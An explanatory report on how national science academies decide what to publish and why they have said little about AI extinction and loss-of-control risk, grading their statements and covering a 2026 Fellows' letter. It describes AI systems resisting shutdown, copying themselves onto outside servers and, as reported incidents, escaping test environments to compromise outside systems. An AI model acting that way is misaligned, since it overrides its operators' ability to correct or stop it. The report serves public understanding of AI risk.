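# Why national science academies have said little about catastrophic and loss-of-control AI risk

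## What are national science academies, and how do they decide what to say?

A national science academy is a self-governing body of scientists that honours research and advises its country's government and public. Members elect new members for life, based on their research. The academy usually gives its advice in reports. A government or the academy picks a question, a group of volunteer experts reviews the evidence, and the academy publishes the result. Academies have published a good deal about artificial intelligence (AI), but little about whether AI systems might kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. How to interpret that gap depends partly on how academies decide what to include in their reports.

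The Royal Society in London received its founding charters in the 1660s, according to *The Royal Society*, a profile by Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy. It elects scientists as Fellows, or as Foreign Members if they are from abroad. Congress created the US National Academy of Sciences in 1863 as a private, nongovernmental institution. It has about 2,700 American and 500 international members, according to the Clarke Forum (2025), a lecture programme at Dickinson College. Academies of engineering (1964) and medicine (1970) followed under the same charter, and the three work together as the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (NASEM, or "the National Academies"). Although NASEM is private, most of its funding comes from the government, as the watchdog group POGO (2021) points out.

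Other academies have closer ties to government. In New Zealand, an Act of Parliament makes expert advice "to the Government and the community" one of the legal functions of the national academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi, according to its *Terms of Reference* (2025). The academy picks some topics itself, and the government commissions other reports, sometimes through the Prime Minister's Chief Science Adviser. In Europe, about 110 academies review evidence for the European Commission through a consortium called SAPEA. When the Commission wanted advice on AI in July 2023, Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager set the question, which was about the "successful and timely uptake" of AI in science.

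Being elected to an academy does not entitle a scientist to speak for it. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* reported that 42 Fellows and Foreign Members wrote to the Royal Society's president, Paul Nurse, on 16 September 2026 to say that AI had become an emergency. They asked the Society to adopt their view, and until it does, the letter represents only its signatories.

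### How far a document commits an academy

Academies publish some statements without adopting them as their own position. They commit themselves most strongly in a consensus report, in which a whole committee of experts accepts the findings and the academy issues them in its own name. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the US National Academies (NASEM), states in its front matter that such a report "represents the position of the National Academies on the statement of task". The statement of task is the written question that NASEM and a sponsor agree on before the work starts, so the report does not commit NASEM to a position on anything outside that question.

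An academy's governing council can also issue a statement without convening a study. The National Academy of Sciences' council did this with its *NAS Council Policy Statement on Objectivity, Independence, and Excellence* (2024), which concerns the institution's own standards of work. An academy's president can make official statements faster, but without a committee's review of the evidence. Several academies can also issue a joint statement, as the science academies of the G7 countries (the S7) do before G7 summits. Each academy may have to formally approve a joint text. For example, the Councils of both the Royal Society and the Royal Society of Edinburgh had to approve a series of primers that help judges with scientific evidence, according to the Royal Society's *Science Advice and Law* (2023).

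Workshop proceedings commit an academy to much less than consensus reports do. They record what participants said, and the National Academies ask reviewers, in their review guidelines, to flag any line that a reader might mistake for a consensus judgement. The National Academies also publish papers by named experts, in two formats called rapid expert consultations and issue papers. They tell prospective sponsors that neither format contains consensus findings or recommendations. The views in a rapid expert consultation belong to its authors, even though the National Academies review the text before release.

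An academy commits itself least when it hosts a conference. A publication's title doesn't show whether it is an academy's own report or a conference summary. In May 2024 the Royal Society published *Science in the Age of AI*, a peer-reviewed report with recommendations. On 11 and 12 June it hosted a US–UK forum of the same name, whose summary the National Academy of Sciences published as *Science in the age of AI* (2025). The Royal Society's own views on AI are in the May report, not in the remarks of speakers at the forum.

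### A NASEM consensus study from request to release

NASEM's study of AI and biology, which produced *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, is a useful example because it came close to the subject of catastrophe. President Biden ordered the study in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The Department of Defense sponsored it, with support from the National Academy of Sciences.

Before a National Academies study begins, staff and board members work out its statement of task, duration and cost with the sponsor. Staff then write a prospectus, which the Executive Committee of the National Research Council's Governing Board must approve before a formal proposal goes to the sponsor, according to an archived National Academies page on the process. The Governing Board often changes the task and occasionally turns down a study as "inappropriately framed or not within its purview", according to the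 National Academy of Engineering. *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* commits the National Academies to refusing work "for which an evidence base is insufficient" and projects that would require value judgements. The National Academies also want a sponsor or other decision maker who can act on the advice.

**Choosing the committee.** After a study is funded, NASEM seeks nominations from many sources, including sponsors. It weighs expertise, range of perspective, open-mindedness and diversity, and it tries to include some academy members. For committees covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act, appointments are provisional during a public comment period of 20 calendar days, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. An academy report can be written almost entirely by people who are not elected members of any academy. The biology study's roster marks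 only one of its twelve committee members, Bradley Malin of Vanderbilt University, as an elected member of any of the three academies.

**Screening for conflicts of interest.** The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) defines conflicts of interest as financial. Candidates have a conflict if they, a spouse or partner, or a dependent child hold a financial interest that the committee's work could directly and predictably affect. They also have one if they currently work for, advise for pay or sit on the board of an organisation with such an interest. Any amount of income counts, but holdings below $15,000 and diversified funds do not. Research grants count only if they come with restrictions or were not awarded on merit. The National Academies may still appoint someone with a conflict if they can find no available, conflict-free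 candidate with the needed expertise, but they must then disclose the conflict on their website and in the report.

The rules on opinions are less strict. Members must disclose public statements from the past five years that take a position on a central issue, and past ties to organisations that have taken one. Strong views disqualify only people who are closed to learning anything new, though NASEM may add members with contrasting views. A computer scientist who has written that AI could end humanity may therefore serve on an AI committee after disclosing the essay, but a colleague with $20,000 of shares in an AI company generally may not if the findings could directly affect that company. Employees of the sponsor must also bring something unique and have no part in the sponsor's decisions on the subject.

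Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* reports that NASEM's leaders tightened disclosure rules in 2017 after revelations that some committee members had not disclosed ties to industry. POGO judged that even the September 2021 version of the policy fails to keep out people with potentially problematic interests.

**Gathering evidence and deliberating.** A committee hears from outsiders in meetings that are, with few exceptions, open to the public, and NASEM keeps their written submissions on file where anyone can inspect them. The members then discuss and settle their findings in private. The biology committee held three public meetings between August and October 2024. John Jumper, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, contributed to the first. Deliberations and drafts stay confidential, so if a committee discussed a danger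 and dropped it, the published record will not show it.

NASEM sends the draft to outside experts, whose names the committee does not learn until publication. NASEM asks them to judge whether the evidence supports the findings, not whether they would have reached the same ones. One criterion is that a report should answer every part of the statement of task "but not go beyond it or the committee's expertise". The committee must reply to each comment but need not agree with it, and one or two independent monitors decide whether the replies are good enough. Nine reviewers read the biology draft. They did not see the final version before release, and NASEM did not ask them to endorse it.

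**Sign-off and release.** Every committee member and the responsible academy officials must approve the final text. NASEM then sends the report to the sponsor and publishes it. The sponsor gets no chance to suggest changes, so any influence it has on the content must come earlier, mainly through the statement of task.

The whole process typically takes one to three years, according to the website New Space Economy. The biology study was quick by that measure. Its sponsors briefed the committee on 21 June 2024, and the report came out a little under nine months later, on 14 March 2025, more than sixteen months after the executive order. Even on that schedule, the committee held its last public evidence session about five months before the report came out.

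### How the Royal Society arrives at a position

The Royal Society chooses its own subjects. Its governing Council has a standing committee that "determines and directs" the Society's policy programme, according to the Royal Society's *Science Policy Committee*. A second body, described in the Royal Society's *Science Policy Expert Advisory Committee*, follows policy developments and advises on possible future work. The standing committee can therefore put a danger on the agenda even if no government department has asked about it, provided the committee thinks it worth the effort.

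For a large project, the Royal Society sets up a working group of Fellows and outsiders, who may include economists and social scientists, and its Council reviews the resulting major reports. This description comes from an older document, the Society's *Science Policy Centre Prospectus*, but the process is common among British academies. The Academy of Medical Sciences, for example, puts its major reports through peer review, overseen by a committee that a Fellow chairs, and then submits them to its Council for approval.

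*Science in the Age of AI* is an example of this method. A working group of academics and industry figures led the report, according to the Royal Society's *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024). It drew on interviews with Fellows, a survey of patents, a historical literature review, a commissioned classification of AI uses in science, and workshops on topics such as large language models (the systems behind chatbots). The report was then peer reviewed.

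A full report is a slow response to what some people believe is an emergency. The Fellows who wrote to Nurse made a lighter request, that the Society use its influence to convey their view to government and the media. That would be closer to a presidential or Council statement, and would rest more on the judgement of the Society's officers than on a working group's evidence.

### Catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

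People who complain that academies ignore "AI risk" may mean any of several dangers. **Catastrophic AI risk** is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of very many deaths or lasting damage to society, through misuse, accident or the system's own conduct. For example, a terrorist group might use an AI design tool to make a virus more contagious, causing a pandemic that kills five million people before a vaccine stops it. This would be a catastrophe even though the world would recover.

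**Extinction risk**, or existential risk, is the possibility that humanity dies out or, in the wider sense, permanently loses its prospects. The example would become an extinction if the group released several engineered pathogens that spread silently and left no survivors. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from a Washington national security think tank, distinguishes catastrophic from existential events by how well governments can respond. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response and is unmanageable at first, while an existential event threatens to overwhelm every state's ability to respond and to end in irreversible collapse or extinction. The primer treats catastrophic risks as less speculative than existential ones and criticizes the interchangeable use of the terms.

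**Loss of control** occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. For example, an AI program that manages a company's computers might copy itself onto machines elsewhere and keep working after its operators try to shut it down. If engineers needed three weeks to find all the copies, nobody would have been in charge of the program during that time, even if nobody died. In the pandemic example, by contrast, the wrong people directed the AI throughout.

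Specialists disagree about how bad a situation must get before it counts as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that some require there to be no clear path back to control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery. They propose three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, and is the only degree that includes outcomes such as human extinction.

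A report can therefore deal seriously with one of these dangers and leave out the others, as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* did. Its statement of task, which the National Academies publish on the project's page, contains three questions: how AI can increase biosecurity risks, what dangers lie in government-held biological data, and how AI can reduce biosecurity risks. It directs the study to transmissible threats with "epidemic and pandemic-scale consequences", so catastrophic risk through misuse was in scope. Neither the three questions nor the committee's account of its scope mentions human extinction or an AI system that escapes human control.

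The committee had some latitude in reading its instructions. It widened them to include local-scale biological threats. It also excluded general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, except as possible assistants to specialised biological tools, although the first question referred to AI without excluding chatbots. The National Academies explain in the report's introduction that the committee used no classified information and did not intend the study as a threat assessment. A chapter on runaway AI, however, would have gone beyond the statement of task. Reviewers had instructions to object to anything that did, so the chapter would have met objections at review even if all twelve members had wanted it.

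## What have the academies said about catastrophic and loss-of-control AI risk?

Academies have said very little about AI causing human extinction or escaping human control, but a good deal more about people misusing it. The UK's four national academies mentioned existential risk once, in a joint statement in 2023. The science academies of the G7 countries wrote one sentence about risks to human control in 2024. None of the main British, American and G7 documents on AI appears to estimate how likely either outcome is or explain how it could happen. On misuse, NASEM has published a full consensus study on AI and biological threats and a shorter expert paper on AI and cyberattacks.

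Naming a danger takes little effort, so documents can be graded by how far they go. A document may not mention the danger, mention it only in passing, assess it, or recommend that someone act on it. An assessment gives some idea of how likely the danger is or how it would come about, for example by explaining why an AI system might resist being shut down. The grades are not cumulative, because an academy can recommend action against a danger it has never assessed, as the G7 academies did in 2024.

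### Two joint statements on existential risk and human control

The British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Afterwards the UK's four national academies, in *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, called it "crucial" to deal with AI's immediate effects on people's lives and livelihoods and also with "the longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". The signatories were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Academy of Medical Sciences.

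The phrase "existential risk" appears once in a statement of fewer than 400 words. The academies did not explain what they meant by it, why they thought it was a long way off, or who should do what about it. Three paragraphs later, they gave priority to near-term risks, writing that longer-term risks "are important" but near-term risks "must be addressed" because these could "erode trust and hinder adoption of beneficial new technologies". That reasoning is hard to reconcile with a concern about extinction, since someone who feared that AI might kill everyone would be unlikely to put slow adoption among the main harms to avoid.

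It seems fairer to class the statement as a passing mention of existential risk than as a recommendation. The academies did ask for "systems to mitigate" both sets of risks, but not in enough detail for a minister to know what to do about existential risk. Their most concrete offer was for their experts to help future summits and safety bodies with "horizon scanning and responding to risks".

The G7 science academies were more specific in *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024), which gave governments 12 points on AI. In the second, they wrote that as AI systems become more capable and present "greater risks to human control", "formal safety guarantees will be required" before deployment.

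In engineering, a formal guarantee usually means a mathematical proof that a system will stay within stated limits in every situation the proof covers. Testing is weaker because it shows only what a system did in the situations tried. An AI system managing a city's electricity supply might get through 10,000 simulated storms without cutting power to a hospital, then cut it in the next one. A proof would rule that out if its assumptions about the grid were right. The G7 academies also wanted strict testing and later monitoring, ideally by independent bodies.

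This demanding recommendation is the best evidence against the claim that academies have ignored loss of control. The eight signatories, including the Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences, presented the text as "the position of the G7 Science Academies". The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a global network of academies, describes such statements as the consensus of the academies behind them.

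The recommendation is hard to use, though. The academies gave no reason for thinking that AI threatens human control, so readers cannot judge how worried they were. They also set no level of capability at which guarantees become necessary, so a government could accept the recommendation in full and never have to apply it.

Other points in the statement bear on catastrophe less directly. The academies wanted society to set "red lines" through regulators and democratic processes, and developers to demonstrate that their systems do not cross them. They warned that autonomous weapons could make conflicts easier to start and that terrorists might misuse them. They also asked for democratic oversight of decisions to release powerful models openly. On aligning AI with human values, however, they returned to near-term risks and gave a reason similar to that of the British academies, that people need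 to trust AI if they are to adopt it.

Extinction does not come up. The same collection included a statement on nuclear arms control, so the academies cannot have thought threats on a vast scale were outside their remit.

### AI among the G7 academies' other subjects

The G7 academies have paid little attention to AI overall. *Science 7*, a list from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, contains 50 of their statements from 2005 to 2023, and only one has AI in its title. In that 2019 statement, the academies asked governments to manage AI's benefits and risks to society, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *G-7 Science Academies Release Statements on Science and Trust, Artificial Intelligence*.

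The academies are evidently willing to express alarm in a title, as they have on some other subjects. In 2013 they called drug resistance "A Global Threat to Humanity", and in 2021 and 2022 they asked for "urgent" action on biodiversity, the oceans and carbon emissions.

In 2025 the G7 academies issued a statement on advanced technologies that cites the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. It is unclear from the citation alone which of the review's many risks the academies had in mind.

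The G7 science academies issued no statement on AI in 2026. Their statements covered the Arctic, large satellite constellations and brain health, according to the Royal Society's *G7 science academies release 2026 statements on addressing global challenges* (2026). The InterAcademy Partnership's *S7 academies release new statements on brain health, satellite constellations and Arctic* (2026) mentions AI only as something that could help improve brain health. In the satellite statement, the academies did warn about another fast-growing technology, citing space debris, effects on the atmosphere and interference with astronomy.

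The G7 academies publish only a few statements a year, so leaving a subject out is weak evidence that they think it unimportant. And they released their 2026 statements on 20 May, four months before the Fellows wrote to the Royal Society.

### The Royal Society on AI in research

The Royal Society's *Science in the Age of AI* (2024) explores how AI is "transforming the nature and methods of scientific inquiry". Alison Noble, the Oxford engineer who chaired the working group, presented the results at the US–UK forum in June 2024. According to the National Academy of Sciences' summary of the forum, *An inflection point for scientific research*, her group had consulted more than a hundred leading scientists, worked with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and taken part in meetings on AI safety.

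The dangers Noble described were nonetheless dangers to research. Scientists might neglect their traditional expertise as they acquire AI skills, and they might rely on results that nobody else can reproduce. She also asked for ethical guidelines in sensitive fields such as healthcare. It would be unfair to criticize her for leaving out human extinction, since a study of how chemists and biologists use AI need not discuss it.

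The forum's overall remit was broader and included the responsible use of AI, but its summary does not mention extinction or loss of control. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, came closest when he spoke about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. He tried to dispel exaggerated expectations about it, such as the idea that it "thinks". The last speaker was Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society who has written at length about threats to humanity's survival. According to the summary, he discussed astronomical data, robots in space and the chance of AI uncovering new physical theories.

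The summary states that "AI is ultimately a tool" and that whether it helps or harms science depends on how people apply it. This premise may help to explain the gap. Anyone who starts from it will find misuse easier to imagine than loss of control, which requires a system that acts outside anyone's direction.

Parts of the 2024 discussion are out of date. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of AI at Edinburgh, told the forum that generative AI could not produce anything truly novel. By September 2026, Times Higher Education had reported that an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had worked on for about 90 years. The forum's speakers were judging much weaker systems than those that alarmed the Fellows two years later.

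The Royal Society's *Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is narrower still. It sets out how the Society will use AI in its own work, for example to speed up discovery and support scientists.

### The US National Academies on safety-critical systems

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is a consensus study, with funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy, of machine learning in settings where a mistake could injure someone. It focuses on accidents of a kind engineers already know rather than on catastrophic or loss-of-control risk. For example, a self-driving car might fail to recognise a pedestrian and hit her, or a factory robot might mistake a worker for an object it should move.

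In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, committee chair George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania explained how far machine learning falls short of safety-critical standards. Machine-learning researchers may be happy with a system that is right 97% of the time, which would make 30 million errors in a billion decisions. Engineers of safety-critical systems want about one error in a billion.

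The committee explicitly excluded the wider argument over AI. It explained in a note in the summary that the study "focuses strictly and entirely" on machine learning in safety-critical systems. It described "AI safety" as a topic that had advanced in "popular public discourse", with concerns "broader and less well defined" than its own.

The complaint about definitions has some merit, given the disagreements Stix and colleagues found. But treating the subject as mainly a matter of popular discourse was odd, because the National Academy of Sciences had itself signed the G7 academies' statement about risks to human control the year before.

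### The US National Academies on misuse

NASEM has gone furthest on biology. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assesses what AI could contribute to biological threats. It concludes that the biological design tools then available could help someone design a toxin but could not design a new self-replicating virus from scratch. The study also makes recommendations about misuse, and the title of NASEM's announcement includes the statement "Monitoring and Mitigation Will Be Needed to Protect Against Misuse".

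NASEM does not appear to have published an equivalent study of loss of control. Such a study would identify the abilities an AI system needs to evade its operators, assess whether any current system has them, and describe the warning signs to look for.

The National Academies' work on cyberattacks comes closer to catastrophic risk. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (June 2026) is a rapid expert consultation, so its views belong to its authors. They expected AI to favour attackers in the near term. Attackers can readily use it to find flaws, write code to exploit them and trick people into letting them in faster. Defenders' work is harder to speed up because they have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and repair systems without breaking them. For example, an attacker with a capable AI model might break into a hospital's records in an afternoon, while the hospital might need three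 weeks to test a repair and install it safely.

The experts also thought that restricting access to the most capable models, controlling exports of AI hardware and limiting the distribution of models could slow attackers down. They expected the effect to be temporary, because the capabilities spread through openly released models, among other routes. In the longer term, they thought AI could favour defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do and could use AI to find and repair flaws continuously.

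NASEM's experts explained how AI could help attackers and judged who would benefit first, although they acknowledged that there is no widely accepted way to measure how good AI systems are at attack or defence. This suggests that an academy might also be able to assess loss of control, even when the evidence looks thin.

The consultation describes several elements of a loss-of-control scenario. The National Academies' experts observed that generative AI systems come with no clear guarantees about their behaviour, and that even expert users may be unable to predict or explain what the systems do in some situations. They noted the rise of agentic systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with growing independence, and warned that errors could spread through automated work. They also warned that vital infrastructure could face "autonomous, AI-enabled attacks" too large for human defenders to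 handle.

In the executive summary and opening chapter, however, the experts did not combine these observations into a scenario where an AI system evades its own operators. The dangers they describe there are an adversary who uses or manipulates AI, and a fault that spreads. This follows from the statement of task, which covers AI as a tool of attack, a tool of defence and a target.

In 2024, the G7 academies recommended requiring formal safety guarantees before deploying systems that threaten human control. Two years later, NASEM's experts found that generative AI systems lacked clear guarantees of any kind, yet organisations were adopting AI rapidly and widely. If the G7 academies' condition applies to today's leading models, those models do not meet it.

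The experts compared the present with the early years of the internet, when security lagged far behind the technology. Software makers, regulators and insurers improved security later, after major incidents had shown the need. That history is a reasonable guide to cyberattacks, from which companies and governments can usually recover, but a poor guide to extinction or a permanent loss of control, because nobody would be able to learn from the first incident.

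### How NASEM describes its own work on AI safety

NASEM's web page on AI gives a rough idea of how much of its AI work concerns these risks. A copy from February 2026 lists 25 news releases, feature stories and other items, with health, energy, climate and scientific research among the main subjects. One title concerns biosecurity, and another, from April 2022, is "Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems". Titles are a crude guide to contents, though. A 2024 item features the writer Brian Christian, whose book *The Alignment Problem* is about the difficulty of getting AI to do what people intend, and the discussion may well have gone further than its title suggests.

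Better evidence appeared on 24 September 2026, eight days after the Fellows wrote to Nurse. In *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, Kearney (2026) placed NASEM "at the forefront" of efforts to understand what AI advances mean for society. His four main examples were advice on using AI responsibly in research, a consensus report on the future of work, the biology study and the cybersecurity consultation. Neil Shubin, president of the National Academy of Sciences, added that NASEM was "continually seeking opportunities" to explore how people can pursue AI safely.

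Kearney's article gives four examples of NASEM's contribution to AI safety. The list is incomplete, since it omits the study of safety-critical machine learning. But if NASEM had published a study of loss of control or extinction, it is hard to believe that Kearney would have left it out when that danger was in the headlines.

### The documents graded

The grades below for the book-length reports and the cybersecurity consultation are based on summaries, opening chapters, statements of task and the academies' own descriptions, so a brief mention in a later chapter could change a "no mention" to a "passing mention". The grades cover extinction and loss of control, and notes indicate where a document discusses misuse more fully.

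| Date | Issuing body | Type of output | Decisive words | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | UK's four national academies | Joint statement | "the longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk" | Passing mention (extinction) |
| 2024 | G7 Science Academies | Joint statement on AI | "greater risks to human control, formal safety guarantees will be required" | Recommendation (loss of control) |
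| May 2024 | Royal Society | Peer-reviewed report on AI in science | "transforming the nature and methods of scientific inquiry" | No mention |
| June 2024 | Royal Society and National Academy of Sciences | Summary of a forum | "not designed to generate conclusions and recommendations" | No mention |
| 2025 | National Academies | Consensus report on safety-critical machine learning | "concerns raised in AI safety discussions are broader and less well defined" | Passing mention, to exclude the subject |
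| March 2025 | National Academies | Consensus report on AI in the life sciences | "Monitoring and Mitigation Will Be Needed to Protect Against Misuse" | No mention; recommendation on misuse |
| 2025 | National Academies, in Kearney's description | Consensus report on AI and work | "what AI means for the future of work" | No mention |
| 2025 | G7 science academies | Joint statement on advanced technologies | None selected; cites the International AI Safety Report | Not graded |
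| May 2026 | G7 science academies, in the Royal Society's notice | Three joint statements, none on AI | "the global Arctic, large satellite constellations, and brain health" | No mention |
| June 2026 | National Academies | Rapid expert consultation on cybersecurity | "generative AI systems lack clear behavioral guarantees" | No mention; assessment of misuse |
| September 2026 | National Academies, by Kearney | Feature story | "pursued and applied safely and for the benefit of all" | No mention |

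Of the ten graded entries, only three touch on extinction, loss of control or the wider AI safety debate, and in one of those the committee ruled the subject out. None was graded as high as "assessment". Academies have named existential risk and even asked for safeguards against loss of control, but they have not publicly examined whether either danger is real.

Whether academies raise these dangers seems to depend on the type of document. The UK and G7 academies raised them in short joint statements, while the committees that spent months on evidence were working on narrower questions.

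"Near-absent" fairly describes what these academies have said about extinction and loss of control, but not what they have said about catastrophic AI risk as a whole, because NASEM has studied how AI might contribute to a pandemic.

### Where counterexamples might be

The graded documents are all in English and come from NASEM, the G7 academies acting together, and the Royal Society and its British partners. The survey did not cover what the French, German, Canadian, Australian and Chinese academies have published separately, or anything from the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Sciences. It also left out the InterAcademy Partnership's projects on AI and the academies' joint statements to the G20. Any of these sources could include a serious assessment of loss of control, and English-speaking readers would be especially likely to overlook one in French, German or Chinese.

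The French, German, Canadian, Italian and Japanese academies signed the 2024 G7 statement, so they share its position on human control. The Australian, Chinese and Pontifical academies did not sign it, and it is unclear whether they share that position.

### Developments since September 2026

A search of English-language news from 1 October 2026 found no new academy statement on catastrophic or loss-of-control AI risk, and no public reply from the Royal Society to the Fellows' letter.

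Individual scientists have moved faster than the academies. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. They wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and the new body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents.

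Their letter followed cases in which AI models got out of poorly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems. Those incidents resemble the milder degrees of loss of control that Stix and colleagues describe.

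## Which academy members have warned of these risks, and what followed?

Several of the scientists who have warned most prominently that AI could escape human control or cause human extinction are members of national academies. For years they gave their warnings in open letters, journal articles and meetings of their own. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society warned the Society directly and asked it to tell government and the media that AI was an emergency. Six weeks later the Society hosted a conference on AI and mathematics. Neither the Society nor its president, Paul Nurse, appears to have responded publicly to the request by early December.

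### Warnings in the scientists' own names

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are both Fellows of the Royal Society. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%, which is a personal judgement, not a calculation. Bengio, who also belongs to the Royal Society of Canada, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the G7 academies cited in 2025.

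Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, another Fellow of the Royal Society, pointed out in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine with a fixed goal cannot achieve it after someone switches the machine off. If a company tells an AI system to maximise a factory's output, a capable enough system might try to stop its operators from shutting it down, because the factory will produce more if the system keeps running. This could happen even if nobody programmed the system to protect itself. Russell proposes building systems that are unsure what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction.

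Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the US National Academy of Sciences. Martin Rees, a cosmologist and president of the Royal Society from 2005 to 2010, has warned about threats to humanity for longer than any of the others, but AI is only one of his subjects. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100, and engineered diseases were among his main worries.

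In May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and Russell were among hundreds of people who signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its brevity made it easy for people with different views to sign, but left no room to explain how extinction might happen or how likely it was.

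A year later, some of the same people gave a fuller account in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal *Science*. They started from the fact that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. A system with the wrong goals might win people's trust, acquire money and computing power, and copy itself onto servers around the world to avoid being stopped. They thought this could cause a vast loss of life or even human extinction. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Russell was also one of the 25 authors.

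The article counts as an assessment under the grades in the previous section because it explains how the danger could come about, although it gives no probability. Academy members were therefore able to write the kind of analysis missing from the academies' own reports. But they could choose their subject and co-authors, and they did not have to satisfy a committee that included sceptics.

Bengio, Russell and Yao also helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in Britain in October 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed specific limits on AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The G7 academies also referred to "red lines", but left it to others to define them.

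The signatories of the 2023 statement included the heads of leading AI companies, among them Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, a Fellow of the Royal Society. This was one weakness of the statement, because sceptics could reply that such people gain from making their products sound powerful. The mathematicians who wrote to Nurse in 2026 tried to answer that objection.

### The letter to Paul Nurse

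On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics. The effort took 88 hours and used thousands of AI agents in parallel, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). The Fellows wrote to Nurse eight days after the announcement.

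The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of the Fellows who signed it had "any significant involvement with AI companies". Terence Tao, a Fellow and one of the world's most famous mathematicians, supported the letter and publicised it on his blog, but he explained that his collaborations with the AI industry made him ineligible to sign. The Fellows did without his signature to protect their independence, much as NASEM screens its committees for financial interests.

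Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, wrote a guest post about the letter on Tao's blog. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, addressed two common replies to warnings about AI: that people have heard them before, and that AI companies exaggerate for their own benefit. He argued that mathematicians, "perhaps more than other scientists", could see the speed of progress for themselves.

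The Fellows began their argument with mathematics. They wrote that over three months, the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from "around the level of a strong student" to solving several open research questions (quoted in Luckhurst, 2026, *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, Times Higher Education). They judged that the models now matched the best human mathematicians in many areas, and thought there was a significant chance that the models would become superhuman after a similarly short time.

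They also thought it "highly likely" that the systems were about as strong in cybersecurity, the control of autonomous weapons, the development of biological and chemical agents, and targeted misinformation. They added that people must assume the systems were improving just as fast there.

Finally, the Fellows addressed extinction warnings from former employees of AI companies. Times Higher Education reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, had said there was a 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. The Fellows wrote that progress in mathematics had persuaded them that such statements "must not be dismissed as 'hype'". They feared that by the time the danger was obvious to the public, it might be too late to act.

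In 2023, the Royal Society and the UK's other national academies described existential risk as a "longer-term" concern. Adopting the letter would have meant revising that view, since the Fellows thought the danger might arrive before most people noticed it.

Almost 200 researchers had signed the letter by the time Times Higher Education first covered it, and by 19 November about 500 mathematicians had endorsed it in addition to the original 42, according to Luckhurst.

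### Does skill at mathematics imply danger elsewhere?

The Fellows' best-supported claims were about progress in mathematics, because they could read the proofs. Even there, the most famous example is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, accused OpenAI of copying their unusual approach after word of it spread. OpenAI denied having any access to their work, The Straits Times reported. If Buckmaster is right, the model's work was less original than it seemed.

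But the case for rapid progress does not depend on that one result. The Argentine news outlet Infobae, drawing on The Observer, reports in *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) that OpenAI published solutions to 377 more problems in October. Mathematicians still have to check and understand much of this work. Even if many of the solutions turned out to be wrong, the rest would be far beyond what a strong student could do.

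The inference from mathematics to other fields is weaker. In June 2026, more than 150 mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration, warning governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities. They also objected to a similar inference, complaining that companies "misleadingly use specific mathematical tasks as metrics" for general reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*. The declaration came out before the summer's most impressive results, so its scepticism about AI's mathematical ability looks dated, but its objection to treating mathematics as a measure of other abilities still holds.

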